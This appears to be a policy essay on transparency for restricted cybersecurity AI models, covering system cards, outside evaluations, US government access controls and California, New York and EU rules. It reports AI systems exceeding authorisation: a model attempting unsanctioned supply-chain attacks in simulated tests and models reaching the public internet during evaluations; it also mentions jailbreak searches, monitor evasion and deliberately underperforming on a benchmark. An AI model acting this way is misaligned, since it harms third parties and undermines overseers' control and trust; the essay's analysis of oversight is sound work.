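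The small number of users doesn't explain the delay, because OpenAI published a card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6 while it was still testing the safeguards. In that card, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search for universal jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on July 9 for the wider launch. Neither card shows how GPT-5.6-Cyber behaves, because OpenAI trained that model to drop many of the refusals that a jailbreak is meant to defeat.

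A timely card might also have included the honeypot result, which appeared in November in coverage of the model's successor. OpenAI may not have had that result at launch, but it could have added it to an existing card later.

OpenAI linked to GPT-6 Cyber's card in the launch post on November 5. Only a select group had the model then, so most Red customers could read the card before they got access. They could also compare it with the card for Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is built on. The Astra card has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and evading monitors, as well as evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, a safety lab.

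Anthropic has given a general assurance that it tested the Claude Gov models, but it seems to have published no results. The Defense Department does its own tests, so it knows more than the public does. Some of those tests presumably have to stay classified. But Anthropic could test Claude Gov with the same harmless and harmful requests it already uses for its public models and publish how often it refuses each kind, without revealing anything about an agency's work.

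### Tests by outsiders

In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Neither institute appears to have published results for that model. This may have helped OpenAI fix problems, but outsiders learned only that the arrangement existed.

AISI has published results for OpenAI's general models. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models found a way through it. AISI, which also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, switched off the cyber safeguards for all three models and warned that the results don't reflect public deployment.

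That warning applies less to verified users, because AISI's version of Sol had its filters off and was probably closer to what a Blue customer gets than to what the public gets. This reasoning doesn't extend to the permissive models, because AISI didn't include one.

Another AISI test shows why outside checks are useful even when a developer publishes its own. OpenAI said that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than Sol. AISI had told the model only to complete a security evaluation, and another AI system simulated everything the model interacted with, so no real system was at risk.

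Both findings could be correct. OpenAI's honeypot put easy targets next to a hard task, while AISI looked at supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services the target relies on. AISI also turned off the classifiers that should block such attacks. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's summary would have been too confident. GPT-6 Cyber is built on Astra, so AISI's test would be worth repeating on the version that Red customers use.

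Outside testing has its own dangers. OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during evaluations by AISI and Irregular. AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the classifiers to imitate a real attacker's conditions, while Irregular had meant its tests to be isolated. OpenAI stressed that these reduced-safeguard set-ups did not reflect ordinary deployment. That is true for the public, but some verified customers ordinarily use models with reduced safeguards.

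### How the US government became a gatekeeper

Until June 2026, developers decided who got their restricted models. That month, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an order barred foreign nationals from accessing them. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

On June 26, OpenAI said it would supply GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. It started with roughly 20 and named none of them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let it supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable, the version with stricter safeguards,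 stayed offline.

This order of release follows the logic of verified access, though it looks backwards. The people choosing the companies had changed. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that appointees were picking companies one by one: "No law. No process. No oversight."

The approvals for Sol lasted about two weeks, judging by the date of the system card for its wider launch. Fable came back in July. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, was the more lasting change. It sets up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cybersecurity. Developers of "covered frontier models" may give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners".

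The order describes participation as voluntary. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it does not create a mandatory licence, but suggests that federal leverage could turn the review into an industry standard. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others that summer, but announced no agreements and did not disclose how they would evaluate the models. Other developers have good reason to volunteer because Anthropic had lost two products for weeks.

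Outsiders can't check the test or the choice of partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says partner status is among the most sought-after in corporate America, but people outside the administration don't understand it.

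Anthropic tells applicants more clearly than the government does what they need to qualify for access. A small penetration-testing firm can read which certificates and client documents it needs for Red Team Access, while a water company that wants to be a trusted partner has no comparable list.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier of the CVP, "in collaboration with the US government". In its description of the tier, Anthropic doesn't name an agency or say who decides if it and the government disagree. A French grid operator that applied would apparently have to let the US government examine its plans for testing the French grid, and some operators would rather do without the model than agree to that.

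### Reasons for secrecy

The government has sensible reasons to keep its benchmark classified. The tasks may describe how to attack something. A developer that knew them could also train a model to do badly on them and avoid the review, or to do well and advertise the result.

Customers' names are sensitive too, because thieves could use a list of everyone with Red Team Access to choose which accounts to steal. Attackers could use exact refusal rates for narrow kinds of request to find the ones most likely to succeed. For military customers, disclosing a permitted use can also reveal a capability or a plan.

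When security researchers find a flaw, they customarily tell the software's maker, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish. OpenAI followed this custom in August. It described the flaw in Google's V8 engine in some detail, because Google had fixed it, but did not name the mobile operating system or the database in which GPT-5.6-Cyber had found other serious problems. This secrecy protects users for a limited time and has an obvious end point.

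Much of what is missing from the table has no such justification. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that a programme had rejected 1,200 applicants. Withholding the criteria for trusted partners is easier to justify, since impostors could use them to prepare a false application. But Anthropic accepts that risk for a tier that covers exploit development, and relies on evidence it can check with a third party.

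Secrecy also makes it harder to correct official mistakes. Stamos could dispute the case against Fable because he had seen an analysis of Amazon's research. If the government had relied on a classified test instead, he would have had nothing to examine, and Anthropic might have had to accept the result. This is the strongest reason to let at least a few qualified outsiders see such tests.

### Whether safety frameworks and laws apply

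The developers' own frameworks cover restricted versions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, applies to frontier models the company plans to deploy externally and to significant changes in how it deploys existing ones. OpenAI used it to rate GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. Removing the filters from Sol for Blue customers seems to count as a significant change, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a separate assessment of it.

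The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users if Anthropic set criteria for choosing those users and showed that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. The CVP fits these conditions well, but Claude Gov fits them badly because Anthropic can't see the prompts, so the agency would have to provide the equivalent controls itself. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the 2024 wording is more a guide to its reasoning than a current promise.

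Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Supplying a model to any third party generally counts as deployment, even if only a few customers receive it. Supplying it mainly for evaluation does not count, so the copies that AISI and CAISI received would not require a report.

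The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer that builds a very capable model with less computation is not subject to this duty, and outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds the threshold.

If GPT-5.6-Cyber is over the threshold and counts as substantially modified, SB 53 required a report from OpenAI on the day of release. The missing system card would not by itself put OpenAI in breach, because the required information can appear in a document with another name. The launch post covered intended uses, conditions of access and a summary of the risk assessment, which is much of what the law requires. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Retraining that raises completion from 2% to 95% would probably qualify on any ordinary reading, but OpenAI could argue that the model's dangerous abilities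 had hardly changed.

A report could satisfy the law and still leave most of the table's gaps unfilled. Developers have to state the restrictions that apply generally, but they can leave out a private exception for one customer. They don't have to count approvals or removals. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers would probably not have to report a thief who used a stolen Red account to take $10 million from a company.

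SB 53 is even weaker for government versions. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Developers may also redact their reports to protect national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why. Anthropic has published less than that about its tests of Claude Gov.

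New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, SB 53. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Because its wording closely follows SB 53, it will probably treat restricted versions in much the same way.

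The EU's AI Act gives regulators more information than it gives the public. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act also covers models that aren't on general sale, so it should apply to GPT-6 Cyber even if OpenAI offers it only to a few European banks. The Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, which suggests that OpenAI should cover a permissive version in its existing documentation for the base model.

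Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, that file goes to the Commission's AI Office. The companies publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials may therefore know much more about GPT-5.6-Cyber than European customers do. The officials are unlikely to know much about Claude Gov, because Anthropic built it for US agencies and the AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

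### Disclosure proposals and their problems

The simplest improvement would be to publish a system card for every permissive or government version on the day customers get it. The card could be a short supplement to the base model's, like the one for GPT-Rosalind-6, covering refusal rates, behaviour outside the assigned target and any remaining filters. Developers might object that the paperwork would hold back tools that defenders need urgently, but the delay should be days rather than months. OpenAI published a launch-day card for GPT-6 Cyber, and it had already tested GPT-5.6-Cyber for its risk rating before launch.

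Developers could also publish quarterly counts of applications, approvals, rejections and removals for each tier. A tier with six customers might need a range instead of an exact number. A more serious objection is that publishing removals could make a careless company look better than a careful one, because a company that watches its customers closely will find more misuse.

Planted tests would help show how much a report of no misuse can be trusted. Suppose a developer hired people to misuse 50 verified accounts and its monitoring caught 40 of them, a detection rate of around 80%. If five real misusers were as easy to catch, the chance of missing them all would be about one in 3,000, so a report of no misuse would be useful evidence. Real attackers may hide better than hired ones, and the developer would have to keep the test secret from its monitoring staff. But the public would need to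 know only the detection rate, not the methods.

Exceptions for governments need a different arrangement, because some of the details can't be public. A developer could publish how many exceptions it had granted and which general rule each one relaxed, and give the full terms to a cleared reviewer, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general. Under this arrangement, critics could have seen Anthropic's terms expand from intelligence analysis to offensive cyber operations without learning about any particular operation. The customer might refuse even this, and a developer that insisted would risk losing the contract to a rival, so a rule for all suppliers would work better than a voluntary promise.

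For the federal review, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. It also wants federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the classified standards. In response to concerns about cost and delay, the Federation points out that these centres already have secure buildings, qualified staff and Defense Department contracts. The centres don't depend on developers' money, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

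The weak point is that the Defense Department would both designate and pay the assessors, who would be checking the judgement of the NSA, which is part of the department. A centre that depends on the department's contracts might find it awkward to say that the NSA had misjudged a model, especially one made by a company the department was fighting in court. Adding an assessor from a civilian agency would reduce that problem, but it would require finding more people with both the clearance and the skill.
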